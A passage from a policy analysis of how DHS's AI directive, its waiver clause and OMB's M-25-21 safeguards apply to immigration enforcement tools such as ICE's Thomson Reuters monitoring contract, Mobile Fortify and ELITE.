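The waiver clause arguably changes little because the bans that depend on the word "improper" were already weak. None of the published accounts of the directive mentions a definition of the word, although MeriTalk reported that the revision has a new glossary, which defines high-impact AI. If the directive has no definition, DHS decides what is improper, and an official who wants to run a surveillance program can call it proper without needing a waiver.

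The department's use of another vague standard gives this argument some support. Under the Biden administration's rules, safeguards applied when AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision that affected someone's rights. Just Security noted that the phrase literally requires only that the output be an important factor. DHS at first presumed that every AI use related to immigration affected rights, but reversed that for many of them after reading the phrase narrowly. In many cases it seems to have reasoned that a tool did not affect rights if a person reviewed its output. One example was a CBP system that detects people at the border so that agents can intercept them. This is only one standard, applied under a different administration, but it shows DHS interpreting a vague term in favor of fewer restrictions.

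Even vague bans probably have some value. A privacy lawyer inside DHS who thinks a program is improper can cite the directive and ask for a justification, and the inspector general can later do the same. ICE felt obliged to say that it would check its contractor's use of AI against the directive. A waiver would remove these grounds for objecting.

A waiver removes less protection where a ban is already vague, which is another reason to watch the ban on sole reliance on AI most closely. Officials can argue over how much human input is enough, but if a system denies someone benefits and no person has looked at the case, the violation is hard to dispute. To run such a system openly, DHS would need a waiver or a new rule.

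| Prohibited use | Main law | What stays illegal despite a waiver | What a waiver could lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output as the sole basis for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or denial of benefits | Fourth Amendment, due process, Privacy Act | Arrests without probable cause; penalties or denials without fair procedure | The whole ban, wherever AI output alone would satisfy the law |
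| Decisions based on unlawful or improper consideration of race, religion and other traits | Equal protection | Unconstitutional discrimination | Lawful but improper consideration, most plausibly of age or nationality |
| Improper profiling or targeting, including in reprisal | Equal protection, First Amendment | Unconstitutional discrimination; retaliation for protected speech | Lawful but improper profiling; almost nothing on reprisal |
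| Unlawful or improper large-scale monitoring and, since 2026, improper predictions of emotional state or future behavior | Fourth Amendment, Privacy Act | Searches without a required warrant; record systems without public notice | Lawful but improper monitoring, especially of public or purchased data, and lawful but improper predictions |
| Sharing data or AI outputs with third parties for forbidden uses | Privacy Act | Disclosures outside the act's exceptions | Sharing for uses that conflict only with DHS policy |
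| Any other use that breaks law or policy | Whichever law applies to the use | Everything the law forbids | Very little, since other DHS policies would still apply |

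## The government-wide waiver rules that still bind the department

For most of the department's AI, the main government-wide policy that a DHS waiver must comply with is OMB's M-25-21. It requires agencies to apply seven safeguards, which it calls minimum practices, to high-impact AI, but it has no list of prohibited uses. It has its own rule for waiving the safeguards, and the DHS chief AI officer grants those waivers too. M-25-21 does not cover all of the AI that the directive covers.

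### Which uses are high-impact

The safeguards apply when AI output is a principal basis for something an agency decides or does, if the effect is significant, material, binding or legal. Examples include effects on a person's civil rights, privacy or access to government services, and on health, public safety or critical infrastructure. OMB adds that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. An agency therefore cannot conclude that AI is not high-impact just because a person reviews its output, as DHS often seems to have done under the Biden-era rules.

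OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions in certain categories. Several of these cover everyday DHS work:

- law enforcement uses such as identifying suspects, matching faces or fingerprints, monitoring social media, forecasting crime and tracking vehicles over time in public spaces
- risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the United States, including for asylum, detention and travel approval
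- biometric identification in public places that compares one person with many stored records
- decisions on requests for critical federal services and benefits, and the detection of fraud in them
- translation, when the answers are legally binding or the conversation directly informs an agency decision

The DHS ban on sole reliance excludes translation, but OMB's translation category partly makes up for this. If an ICE officer used a translation app to question a driver before an arrest, OMB would probably presume the app to be high-impact. ICE would then have to test the app and train officers to use it.

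Officials can rebut the presumption with a determination, a written finding that a particular use does not meet the definition. They must notify the chief AI officer, who can reverse the determination at any time and must send it to OMB only if OMB asks. A determination is easier to make than a waiver because it needs no formal risk assessment or yearly renewal, and it removes all seven safeguards at once. DHS appears to have used determinations heavily, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*.

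How often agencies need a waiver depends largely on how officials read "a principal basis". OMB's presumed categories include screening people for federal jobs. Yet in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not need the extra scrutiny (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). That may be right for a tool that only sorts paperwork, but if agencies read the phrase narrowly enough, they will rarely need a waiver.

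### The new threshold for human oversight

Under Revision 01, the same high-impact test determines when the directive itself requires human oversight. As MeriTalk reported, the revision no longer has a separate requirement for AI used in significant or final agency decisions.

Suppose software summarizes an asylum applicant's file for the officer who decides the case. Under the 2025 wording, this counted as AI used for a final decision, so oversight was mandatory. Under the new wording, oversight is mandatory only if the summary is a principal basis for the decision. DHS could argue that the officer's judgment is the real basis, even if the officer never opened the pages the summary left out.

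A single threshold is simpler for staff, who no longer have to apply one test for the White House and another for their own department. It also makes determinations more powerful, because an official who finds that a tool is not high-impact removes both OMB's safeguards and the directive's oversight duty without needing a waiver.

### The seven safeguards

For each high-impact use, M-25-21 requires an agency to:

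1. Test the AI before deployment under conditions that reflect real use. If a vendor withholds the model or its data, the agency must test in some other way, such as by querying the service and checking the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. An official must sign it to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects, including possible violations of privacy or civil rights law.
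4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe that reduces the risk of serious harm.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Phrases like "when appropriate" give agencies a lot of discretion. An official who thinks an appeal would be inappropriate can say so instead of seeking a waiver. FedScoop reported that DHS did something similar for an airport screening tool, marking the appeal process as not applicable.

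The safeguards are also weaker than the ones they replaced. *Who Governs Government AI* (Langevin, 2026) compares M-25-21 with the Biden administration's M-24-10. The earlier memorandum required agencies to give public notice in plain language and, when AI affected people's rights, to notify those people and offer ways to opt out. M-25-21 relies more on appeals after the fact, though its impact assessments cover more, including costs and a signed acceptance of risk. OMB made these changes without a vote in Congress, about a year after it issued M-24-10. It could relax the safeguards again, which would allow DHS waivers that now conflict with government-wide policy.

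### Shutdowns and pilots

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact uses met the minimum practices. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function, however important it thinks the tool is, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver. This is the strongest rule in M-25-21 because it makes shutdown the default. DHS has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, according to FedScoop.

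Pilot programs are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies and centrally tracks them. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. According to Langevin, M-25-21 introduced the exemption.

Exempting pilots makes sense because an agency can hardly learn how a tool performs in the field without trying it there. But OMB set no limit on a pilot's size or length, and it did not require agencies to report each pilot within a fixed time. The opt-out is also of little use in enforcement, because a driver recorded by a license plate camera will not usually know about the pilot, and a suspect is unlikely to get a choice.

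### OMB's waiver rule compared with the DHS clause

Section 4(a) of OMB's M-25-21 lets the chief AI officer waive one or more requirements for high-impact AI. Each waiver must cover a specific AI application or component ("component" here presumably means part of an AI system, not an agency within DHS). After assessing the system's risks in its actual context, the officer must determine in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

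The first ground suits cases where a safeguard could do harm. For example, if a tool finds people in the water after a shipwreck, some might die during the wait for a human check. The second ground is easier to apply too broadly, because the agency decides both which of its operations are critical and how much obstruction it will accept. Even so, a chief AI officer who relies on it to waive a safeguard has to explain why that safeguard obstructs that system, and a general preference for speed should not be enough.

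The chief AI officer can grant a waiver without OMB's approval but has to report it to OMB within 30 days. The tool may already be running by then. OMB can still question the decision, and the public should see a summary of it unless law or government-wide policy prevents publication.

The table sets OMB's rule beside the DHS clause. "None reported" means that press accounts of the clause mention no such requirement.

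| | OMB's rule in M-25-21 | DHS clause in Directive 139-08 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer can waive | Requirements for high-impact AI | Any requirement of the directive or its implementing policy, including prohibited uses |
| Scope of one waiver | A specific AI application or part of one | No limit reported |
| Grounds | Compliance would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | None reported |
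| Basis for the decision | Written determination after a risk assessment of the particular system and context | Consideration of the circumstances, with technical and operational reasons on record |
| Who decides | Chief AI officer, in coordination with relevant officials | Chief AI officer, in coordination with relevant officials |
| Delegation | Forbidden | No ban reported |
| Renewal | Officer certifies each year that the waiver is still valid | None reported |
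| Changed conditions | Officer reassesses the waiver after significant changes | None reported |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver | None reported |
| Publication | Summary and justification, where law and policy allow | None reported |
| Intelligence Community members and national security systems | Not covered | Covered |

DHS already has a waiver process that meets most of OMB's conditions. According to Langevin, the department's compliance plan requires a written risk assessment of the specific system. DHS also tracks these waivers in its AI inventory, reports them to OMB and reevaluates them every year. It could use the same process for waivers of its own prohibitions with little extra work.

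### If AI alone denied an immigration benefit

Suppose US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS component that decides applications for work permits and other immigration benefits, wants to clear a backlog. It proposes software that denies weak applications without an officer reading them. If work permits count as government benefits, the directive's ban on relying solely on AI forbids this, but the chief AI officer could waive the ban.

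The software would still be high-impact under M-25-21. The component would have to test it, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. It would also have to provide suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, offer applicants a timely human review and an appeal.

These duties would not restore the ban. OMB does not require a person to approve each denial, so the component might satisfy the oversight rule by having supervisors check a sample. Under the DHS waiver, an applicant could then lose permission to work before any human had looked at the file, and would get a human review only by asking for one.

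To drop the review and the appeal as well, the chief AI officer would need a second waiver, this time under OMB's rule. The officer would struggle to show that letting a person correct mistakes increases overall risk, and would more likely argue that appeals would impede critical operations by taking staff away from security screening. A large backlog might make that argument plausible. But the officer would have to support it with a risk assessment, defend it to OMB and certify it again each year, and the department would normally have to publish a summary.

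As a third option, the officer could avoid the second waiver by certifying the software as a six-month pilot at one office. OMB's safeguards would then apply only where practicable. Applicants at that office might have no realistic way to opt out.

Neither a waiver nor a pilot could override the law. Due process would still apply, and immigration regulations require the officer who denies an application to explain the specific reasons in writing. That wording seems written for a human decision-maker, although DHS might argue that an officer could adopt reasons drafted by the software.

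### How often agencies have used waivers

No government-wide count of waivers under M-25-21 appears to be public. Agencies are supposed to publish a summary of each waiver or state that they have none. Langevin looked at four compliance plans and described existing waivers as "undisclosed" at DHS and the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology. The Labor Department and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington did not expect to need any.

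Most agencies published these plans in September and October 2025, before the April 2026 deadline gave them a strong reason to seek waivers, so the plans reveal little about what agencies have done since. Missing disclosures are also weak evidence that no waivers exist. Langevin cited a 2023 study in which nearly half of federal agencies had not published required AI inventories even though they demonstrably used machine learning.

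Under M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agencies relied mainly on extensions at the end of 2024, which postpone a requirement but do not remove it. OMB reportedly granted extensions for 206 of the 227 systems that agencies had identified as affecting rights or safety.

That would leave only 21 systems in the whole government without an extension, yet DHS alone reported 24 that already complied. The two counts must differ in date or definition, so the government-wide share is only a rough estimate. If it is close, most agencies were not ready for the safeguards when they were due.

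M-25-21 has no similar procedure for extensions. An agency whose tool does not meet a safeguard now has to fix the tool, shut it down, obtain a waiver, run it as a pilot or determine that it is not high-impact. The last two options are probably more attractive than they were in 2024, and a low number of waivers would not show that agencies were applying the safeguards.

### Intelligence offices and national security systems

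M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system. By statute, national security systems include systems that handle classified information. OMB also exempts members of the Intelligence Community from sections 4(a) and 4(b), which contain the high-impact rules, the waiver rule and the seven safeguards. That exemption applies even to their AI outside national security systems.

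Within DHS, the Intelligence Community includes the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and the Coast Guard's intelligence arm. ICE and CBP are not members, so OMB's rules still apply to their ordinary enforcement tools. The rules would not apply to a tool that ICE ran as part of a national security system. Directive 139-08 and its waiver clause cover AI in all of these settings.

Until June 2026, separate rules governed these uses. President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, known as NSM-25, in October 2024. A companion framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including making the final determination of a person's immigration status and inferring people's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason. As late as December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* told agencies that other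 policy governed national security systems and that they should consult the existing guidelines.

President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it along with "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was a companion to NSM-25 and almost certainly counts as associated guidance. The framework's prohibited uses are therefore very likely no longer in force.

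NSPM-11 itself bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It also requires their use of AI to respect the Constitution and laws protecting Americans' privacy. These limits are much more general than the old list, and they mostly repeat what the law already requires. The word "unauthorized" might go beyond existing law, but DHS could argue that a waiver from its chief AI officer counts as authorization.

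The White House told OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems to write a more detailed policy for AI in these systems within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets out the cybersecurity role of the committee, which is an interagency body. The new policy should be as consistent as possible with rules like M-25-21, but only "to the extent appropriate". No such policy appears to be public. OMB and the committee may have missed the deadline or issued a policy without releasing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex.

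For now, the known rules for this part of DHS are the Constitution, statutes such as the Privacy Act, the general limits in NSPM-11 and the directive itself. Members of the Intelligence Community must also follow procedures approved by the attorney general for handling information about Americans. None of these clearly replaces OMB's requirements on testing, human oversight and appeals, so waiving one of the directive's prohibitions would remove more protection here than elsewhere in the department.

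Experts disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change, because both administrations held commanders and agency heads accountable for AI. In the same piece, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum drew a line against unlawful domestic surveillance but left open who decides where the line is. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, dismissed the memorandum's assurances about rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

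Horowitz has a good point about accountability in the military, but losing specific prohibitions is a larger change for DHS, which deals mainly with people inside the country or trying to enter it. Nguyen's question is more relevant here, because if the chief AI officer has to answer it when considering a waiver for an intelligence tool, the public may never learn the answer.

NSPM-11 contains a stricter waiver rule for a different purpose. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agency heads may allow exceptions for no more than a year. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. OMB and the committee could set similar conditions for waivers of AI safeguards in national security systems, if they have not already done so.

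## ICE's contract to monitor up to one million people

In September 2026, the month the revised directive took effect, ICE awarded a five-year agreement worth up to $125 million to Thomson Reuters Special Services (TRSS), a US unit of the Canadian information company Thomson Reuters. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agreement will enable ICE to monitor one million people and identify potentially criminal or fraudulent behavior before it happens.

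The revised directive still bans improper large-scale monitoring and improper predictions of future behavior, but the chief AI officer can waive those bans. FedScoop's October article on the directive discussed ICE's contract alongside the waiver clause, and some of its sources questioned whether ICE would have to obey the bans. Neither DHS nor ICE has announced a waiver for the program, and FedScoop reported none.

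### From CACI to Thomson Reuters

ICE has bought this kind of monitoring for years. In 2018 it planned to pay TRSS about $6.8 million for a system that would track 500,000 identities a month, according to The Baron's *Thomson Reuters to help US Immigration and Customs Enforcement* (2018). Documented's *Thomson Reuters Analysts Process Data to Help ICE Agents Make Arrests* (2020) reported that the contract required both software and trained analysts to vet the data, partly to reduce the number of false leads sent to ICE.

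In September 2020 DHS hired CACI, a defense and national security technology company, to provide a larger service. CACI's system had to be able to monitor one million people, using sources that included the "deep web", the part of the internet that search engines do not index. ICE also wanted to share the information with partners, including some outside the United States. Wilkinson drew these details from contract papers that Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained through a public records request. DHS committed about $106 million over the life of the contract.

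Wilkinson gives March 2025 as the contract's end date, but it may have run a year longer. FedScoop's *ICE seeks proprietary data and tech* quotes a June 2025 email in which a contracting officer still called CACI "the incumbent".

ICE began looking for a successor on 30 May 2025 with a request for information, a notice in which an agency asks companies what they could offer. Biometric Update's *ICE withdraws $125M sole-source Thomson Reuters surveillance data deal* reports that ICE received more than 50 responses and at first judged 17 businesses capable of this type of work. According to the article, ICE then rewrote the requirement around proprietary capabilities, concluded that only TRSS could meet it, and announced in July 2026 that it would award the agreement without competition.

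The plan drew wide attention after 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’* reported that ICE's documents listed "voters fraud" as one of the purposes. ICE dropped the plan on 12 August. Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters* linked the reversal to the public outcry, but ICE cited only "industry feedback", which it did not publish.

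ICE then opened the work to competition and received one offer, from TRSS. Three companies had bid for the 2020 contract, but a single offer does not prove that ICE wrote the requirement to suit one company. ICE has not explained how it changed the requirement after August or which companies received the final version, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s $125M Thomson Reuters deal adds data layer to identity targeting systems*.

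### What ICE sought and what it has bought

Most of what is known about the system comes from the May 2025 request and ICE's 2026 justification for skipping competition, both of which predate the award. ICE later took the justification down, and the surviving public copy has six of its eight pages.

In those papers, continuous monitoring means software keeps checking a list of people or companies against incoming records. A new arrest, court filing or last known location can trigger an automatic alert to ICE. The justification also called for graph analysis, which treats people, addresses, phone numbers and businesses as points in a network and looks for unusual links between them. For example, if 40 visa applicants listed the same small apartment as their address, the software could flag the apartment and everyone connected to it. Statistical models would also assign risk scores.

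Much of the data would come from CLEAR, Thomson Reuters' investigative platform, which combines public and commercial records. Depending on a user's permissions, it can provide driver's license details, criminal histories, property records and voter registrations. TRSS would add live jail and arrest data, court records from across the country and, on request, social media posts. The justification also mentioned license plate readers, shipping data and cryptocurrency transactions. In 2025 ICE had also asked for advertising data and communications records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE commits more than $21M to Thomson Reuters intelligence and surveillance services*.

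The 2025 papers are the clearest evidence that ICE wanted AI. Hansen's *ICE Seeks AI-Powered Sweeping Surveillance Tool* described a platform for automated and human analysis. ICE envisioned data scientists building predictive models, and it listed machine learning models among the products a contractor might deliver. Models trained on the government's proprietary information would become government property, so ICE could keep using them after the agreement ended.

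What ICE has bought is much less clear. The award is a blanket purchase agreement, which sets terms and a spending ceiling through 29 September 2031 but commits money only when ICE places an order. By the end of November 2026, Biometric Update had found seven orders worth about $27.65 million, more than a fifth of the ceiling in roughly two months. The largest, a $19.65 million order funded by ICE's Office of Intelligence, covers analytical support until September 2027. Smaller orders support ICE headquarters, its centers on human trafficking and cross-border financial crime, and the program that oversees foreign students and the schools that enroll them. The public descriptions do not show whether any order includes risk scores or a predictive model.

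| | Request of May 2025 | Justification of July 2026 | Award and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One million people or entities | Up to one million people or entities | One million people, according to Wilkinson |
| Alerts | Continuous monitoring with alerts | Alerts on new records, jailings, encounters and last known locations | No public detail |
| Prediction | Predictive models, to find crime before it happens | Risk scores from statistical models | Same general aim, according to Wilkinson; no public detail on models |
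| Use of AI | Machine learning models among possible products | Risk models and graph analysis | ICE has not confirmed any |
| Money | No price published | $25 million a year for five years | Ceiling of $125 million; about $27.65 million ordered |

On 30 November, ICE awarded TRSS a contract for license plate data worth up to $1.2 million, separate from the $125 million agreement. The data can show where a car has been over time. Biometric Update could not establish whether the license plate records feed into ICE's other targeting systems.

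### The company's defense and the objections

In April 2026, five months before the award, Thomson Reuters (2026) wrote in its defense that its investigative products "are not surveillance tools" and that CLEAR contains nothing for which police traditionally need a warrant. CLEAR does not include anyone's citizenship or immigration status. The company checks customers' credentials, monitors how they use the product and can cut off those who misuse it. Its standard terms forbid customers from passing CLEAR data to third parties.

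This defense is fair for a product that an investigator uses to look up one suspect, but it is a poor fit for the service ICE described in July, in which CLEAR is one source for a system that watches a long list of people and sends alerts. Legal Tech Monitor's *Tell the Whole Truth, Thomson Reuters* (2026) argued that CLEAR's power comes from combining records that reveal little separately, and that agents can infer immigration status from the rest of the data. The first argument is more important because DHS already holds the government's immigration records, so leaving immigration status out of CLEAR probably protects few people from ICE.

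On 12 August, the day ICE dropped its no-competition plan, the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups wrote to the chief executive of Thomson Reuters. Their letter, EPIC's *End the Sale of Commercial Surveillance Products Circumventing Fourth Amendment Protections* (2026), asked the company to withdraw from its existing contracts and disclose every government contract involving CLEAR. The groups argued that agencies buy data to avoid the warrant they would need to collect it themselves. Common Dreams reported that civil liberties groups, in a separate letter, asked two Senate committees for hearings and a law against such purchases.

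The groups acknowledged to the company that "loopholes in current law may permit" the practice, so their complaint is a good test of the directive's ban on monitoring that is lawful but improper.

A committee representing about 200 of the company's employees also objected. It asked the company to take no new business from DHS or ICE until an independent board had audited how the agencies used its records products in 2026 (Ginsburg, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Employees Demand That ICE “Leave Our Cities”*). The company replied that it assesses its effects on human rights every three years. It completed the last assessment in 2025, so the next would come about two years into the new agreement. An audit by the company would be a weak substitute for one by DHS, because DHS decides whom to monitor and what to do about an alert.

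### Whether the program is improper large-scale monitoring

The directive bans improper AI-driven monitoring that is "systemic or large-scale". Monitoring a list of one million is large-scale on any ordinary reading, even if some entries are companies. If AI does the monitoring, whether the ban applies depends on whether the monitoring is improper.

ICE has a reasonable case for this monitoring. It told companies in 2025 that it wanted to "proactively scrutinize known or suspected crime", and two of its orders support work on human trafficking and financial crime. An alert that a wanted trafficker has just entered a county jail is hard to object to. ICE can also point out that private customers buy much of the same data.

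How people get onto the list matters more than any of this, but the published accounts do not explain it. If ICE lists only people with an open investigation or a deportation order, the program resembles ordinary police work on a very large scale. But the papers also mention "screening and vetting", which could bring in people nobody suspects of anything. They also do not explain how someone would get off the list.

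In its July justification, ICE tied the work to a presidential mandate on voter fraud and to a need to identify unaccompanied minors. ICE did not explain how identifying children would help it find fraud, according to *Wired* reporting cited in The Week's *ICE is using a major data broker to mine for ‘fraud’*. It is a crime for noncitizens to vote in federal elections, so a narrow investigation could be legitimate. Running voter rolls through a monitoring system would be much harder to defend, because most people on them are citizens exercising a constitutional right. It is not publicly known whether the final agreement keeps either purpose.

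ICE also asked for "academic risk flagging" without defining it. The phrase may refer to sham schools, since the 2025 request mentioned investigations of school fraud. It could also mean scoring foreign students. If the scores drew on the students' political posts, the program would come close to violating the ban on targeting people for exercising their constitutional rights.

### Whether the program predicts future behavior

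The ban on predictions fits even more closely. In 2025 ICE wrote that it wanted to identify criminal and fraudulent behavior "before crime and fraud can materialize". That means predicting future behavior by almost any definition, though the ban covers only improper predictions.

ICE could answer that it is looking for signs of things people have already done. Forty applications from one apartment may be evidence that the applicants made false statements, and finding that evidence requires no forecast. This answer works for much of the graph analysis, but less well for a risk score attached to someone who has not yet done anything wrong.

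An expert told Wilkinson that most of the available research shows nobody can consistently predict who will become a criminal. Even an accurate model could wrongly flag many people on a list this long. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the people monitored will commit a serious fraud, and that a model catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Out of a million people, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 11 in 12 of those flagged would be innocent. If ICE listed only people it already had good reason to suspect, and one in ten was planning a fraud, only one in 11 of those flagged would be innocent.

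These numbers are invented, but they show why a finding that the predictions are proper should depend on who is on the list and how often the model is wrong. ICE has published no error rate for any model under this agreement.

### What ICE's assessment could conclude

When FedScoop asked about the agreement, an ICE spokesperson said that, to the extent TRSS uses AI for the contract, "ICE OCIO will assess the specific role and intended use of the SI capabilities" and check that they are consistent with the directive. The spokesperson did not claim that the agreement complied with the directive. OCIO is the office of ICE's chief information officer, and SI is the administration's new term for AI.

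By then, ICE had already signed the agreement and placed the first four orders. The office doing the assessment is also part of the component that wants the tool. ICE has not published a result. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, a DHS spokesperson declined to comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

ICE's simplest option would be to call the monitoring proper. The department has already accepted ICE's Hurricane Score, which predicts whether people will abscond. ICE would then need no waiver, and no known rule would require it to publish its reasons. OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI could still apply, though ICE might argue that they don't because the system only produces leads for agents to investigate.

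ICE could instead decide that the program involves no AI that the directive covers. This is plausible for a simple alert, since software can match a name against a jail's booking list without machine learning. The directive restricts only AI, so it would not stop ICE from monitoring a million people with simpler software. ICE would find it much harder to exclude risk scores from statistical models. It also could not easily argue that the AI belongs to TRSS, because the directive covers work that others do on the department's behalf.

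Third, ICE could change the program by dropping the risk scores, limiting the list to people under investigation, or having analysts check each alert, as its earlier contract with TRSS required. Because ICE buys through separate orders, it could leave a disputed feature out of the next order without canceling the agreement. Changing the program seems the best outcome, since ICE would keep the useful alerts and lose mainly the parts that are hardest to justify, but it becomes less likely as ICE builds more of its work around the system.

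Finally, the chief AI officer could waive the ban, though this is probably the least likely outcome because ICE can get the same result by calling the program proper. A waiver would be more useful if someone inside DHS, such as a privacy lawyer, had already concluded in writing that part of the program was improper. It would settle that objection and let the work continue, possibly until the agreement ends in 2031.

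The lack of any announced waiver is only weak evidence that none exists, because the clause, as reported, does not require public notice.

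## How the department has exempted AI tools from safeguards

No waiver of a DHS prohibition is publicly known, so the best available evidence of how the department might use the power is how it has used the discretion it already had. The chief AI officer can decide that an AI tool does not need the government-wide safeguards, and the department's AI inventory records many of these decisions. According to the *Glossary* on a website that republishes the inventory, the officer reviews each use and explains the classification.

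DHS published its 2025 AI inventory on 28 January 2026, OMB's deadline. FedScoop counted 51 active uses that DHS classed as high-impact, 108 that it did not, and 46 that OMB presumes to be high-impact but DHS determined were not. DHS therefore exempted nearly half of the uses that might otherwise have needed safeguards.

The practice began before the current administration. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, reported 27 similar determinations under the Biden-era rules and 39 uses that did affect safety or rights. The determinations made up about four in ten of these cases, so the share has risen only a little since then.

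### Mobile Fortify and its unfinished safeguards

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP use to identify people in the field. An officer photographs a face or an identity document, or scans fingerprints with the camera, and the app sends the data to CBP. Matching systems compare it with existing records and return possible matches with biographical details. The face matching uses technology from NEC, a Japanese company, and searches millions of records, including passport and visa photos, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

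DHS classed the Mobile Fortify app as high-impact, so it did not formally exempt the app from any safeguards. But ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, and eight months later DHS's *Mobile Fortify* inventory entry still listed every safeguard as in progress, including the testing that should come before deployment, the impact assessment, operator training and an appeal process. ICE had not yet identified the app's potential impacts and planned to do so during the assessment.

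None of this broke OMB's rules at the time, because agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. In effect, the year-long grace period temporarily exempted AI tools from all the safeguards, without the written justification that a waiver requires.

ICE also wrote that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models behind the app, because CBP owns and operates them. It is sensible for two agencies not to repeat the same tests on the same model, but OMB requires tests under conditions that reflect real use. CBP also uses this matching infrastructure at airports and border crossings, where travelers usually stand still in good light. A photo taken on a dark street is harder to match, so CBP's tests would be enough for ICE only if they included the kind of photos ICE officers take. It is not publicly known whether they did.

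By the 2026 update, ICE had changed its answer about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." The entry gives no results from that monitoring and no performance rate, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) pointed out.

The missing error rate matters because ICE reportedly treats a match as close to proof. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a case documented by 404 Media in which the app misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. ICE had called the app's results a "definitive" determination of immigration status. The case shows why an officer should not rely on a match alone, though not how often the app is wrong.

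In a coalition letter, EPIC (2025) objected that treating a face match as definitive conflicts with the department's last known face recognition policy, Directive 026-11, which bans using the technology as the sole basis for enforcement. A separate policy, Directive 139-08, has a similar ban for AI in general. If Directive 026-11 is still in force, the chief AI officer could not permit arrests based only on a face match by waiving Directive 139-08 alone.

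### The reasoning behind the ELITE exemption

DHS exempted ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a tool that ICE bought from the data analysis company Palantir and began using on 7 June 2025. DHS's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, describes a narrow use of AI, in which commercial language models pull addresses out of messy documents such as rap sheets and warrants and put them into a standard format. Officers receive leads containing these addresses, decide which leads to pursue and share them with other offices.

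As a law enforcement tool, ELITE fell into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact. DHS determined that it was not high-impact, arguing mainly that its output is "limited to normalized address data" and that officers review and validate the output before acting, and base enforcement decisions on a full investigation.

404 Media's *‘ELITE’* gives a much broader account, based on internal ICE material and an official's testimony. It describes a map of potential deportation targets, a dossier on each person and a score for how likely the person is to live at the listed address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) also cites officers' sworn testimony about using ELITE to look for "target rich" areas.

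Both accounts could be accurate. The map may be ordinary software that displays data from many sources, with AI supplying only the addresses from criminal records. If so, DHS has described the AI correctly, and its exemption is easier to defend. But if AI also produces the confidence score, the entry leaves out an important output. And if many of the map's addresses come from the language models, AI output could be a principal basis for choosing which neighborhood to raid, even though it does not determine whom officers arrest there. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that ELITE's precise data sources, accuracy and safeguards for human review are not public, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

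The argument from human review is weaker, because under OMB's definition AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Review can still be relevant, since an officer who investigates thoroughly may end up relying on evidence other than the AI's output. But DHS has to show that this happens in practice, not just state that officers review the output.

DHS has also reached the opposite result for tools with similar human review. CBP officers manually verify the output of a tool described in DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, and CBP does not use it as the sole basis for a decision, yet DHS classed it as high-impact. In 2024 Hysen found that ICE's Hurricane Score affected rights because it was one of many factors in officers' decisions. DHS could answer that those tools help officers judge a person, while ELITE only finds an address. That difference supports the argument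 about narrow output but not the argument about human review.

### Whether human review is independent of the AI

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, a research analyst at Democracy Forward writing in a personal capacity, disputes the human review argument. Froude argues that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it. By the time an officer sees the output, the system has selected which sources to use and what to leave out. The officer cannot then disregard the output, and it becomes part of the basis for whatever happens next.

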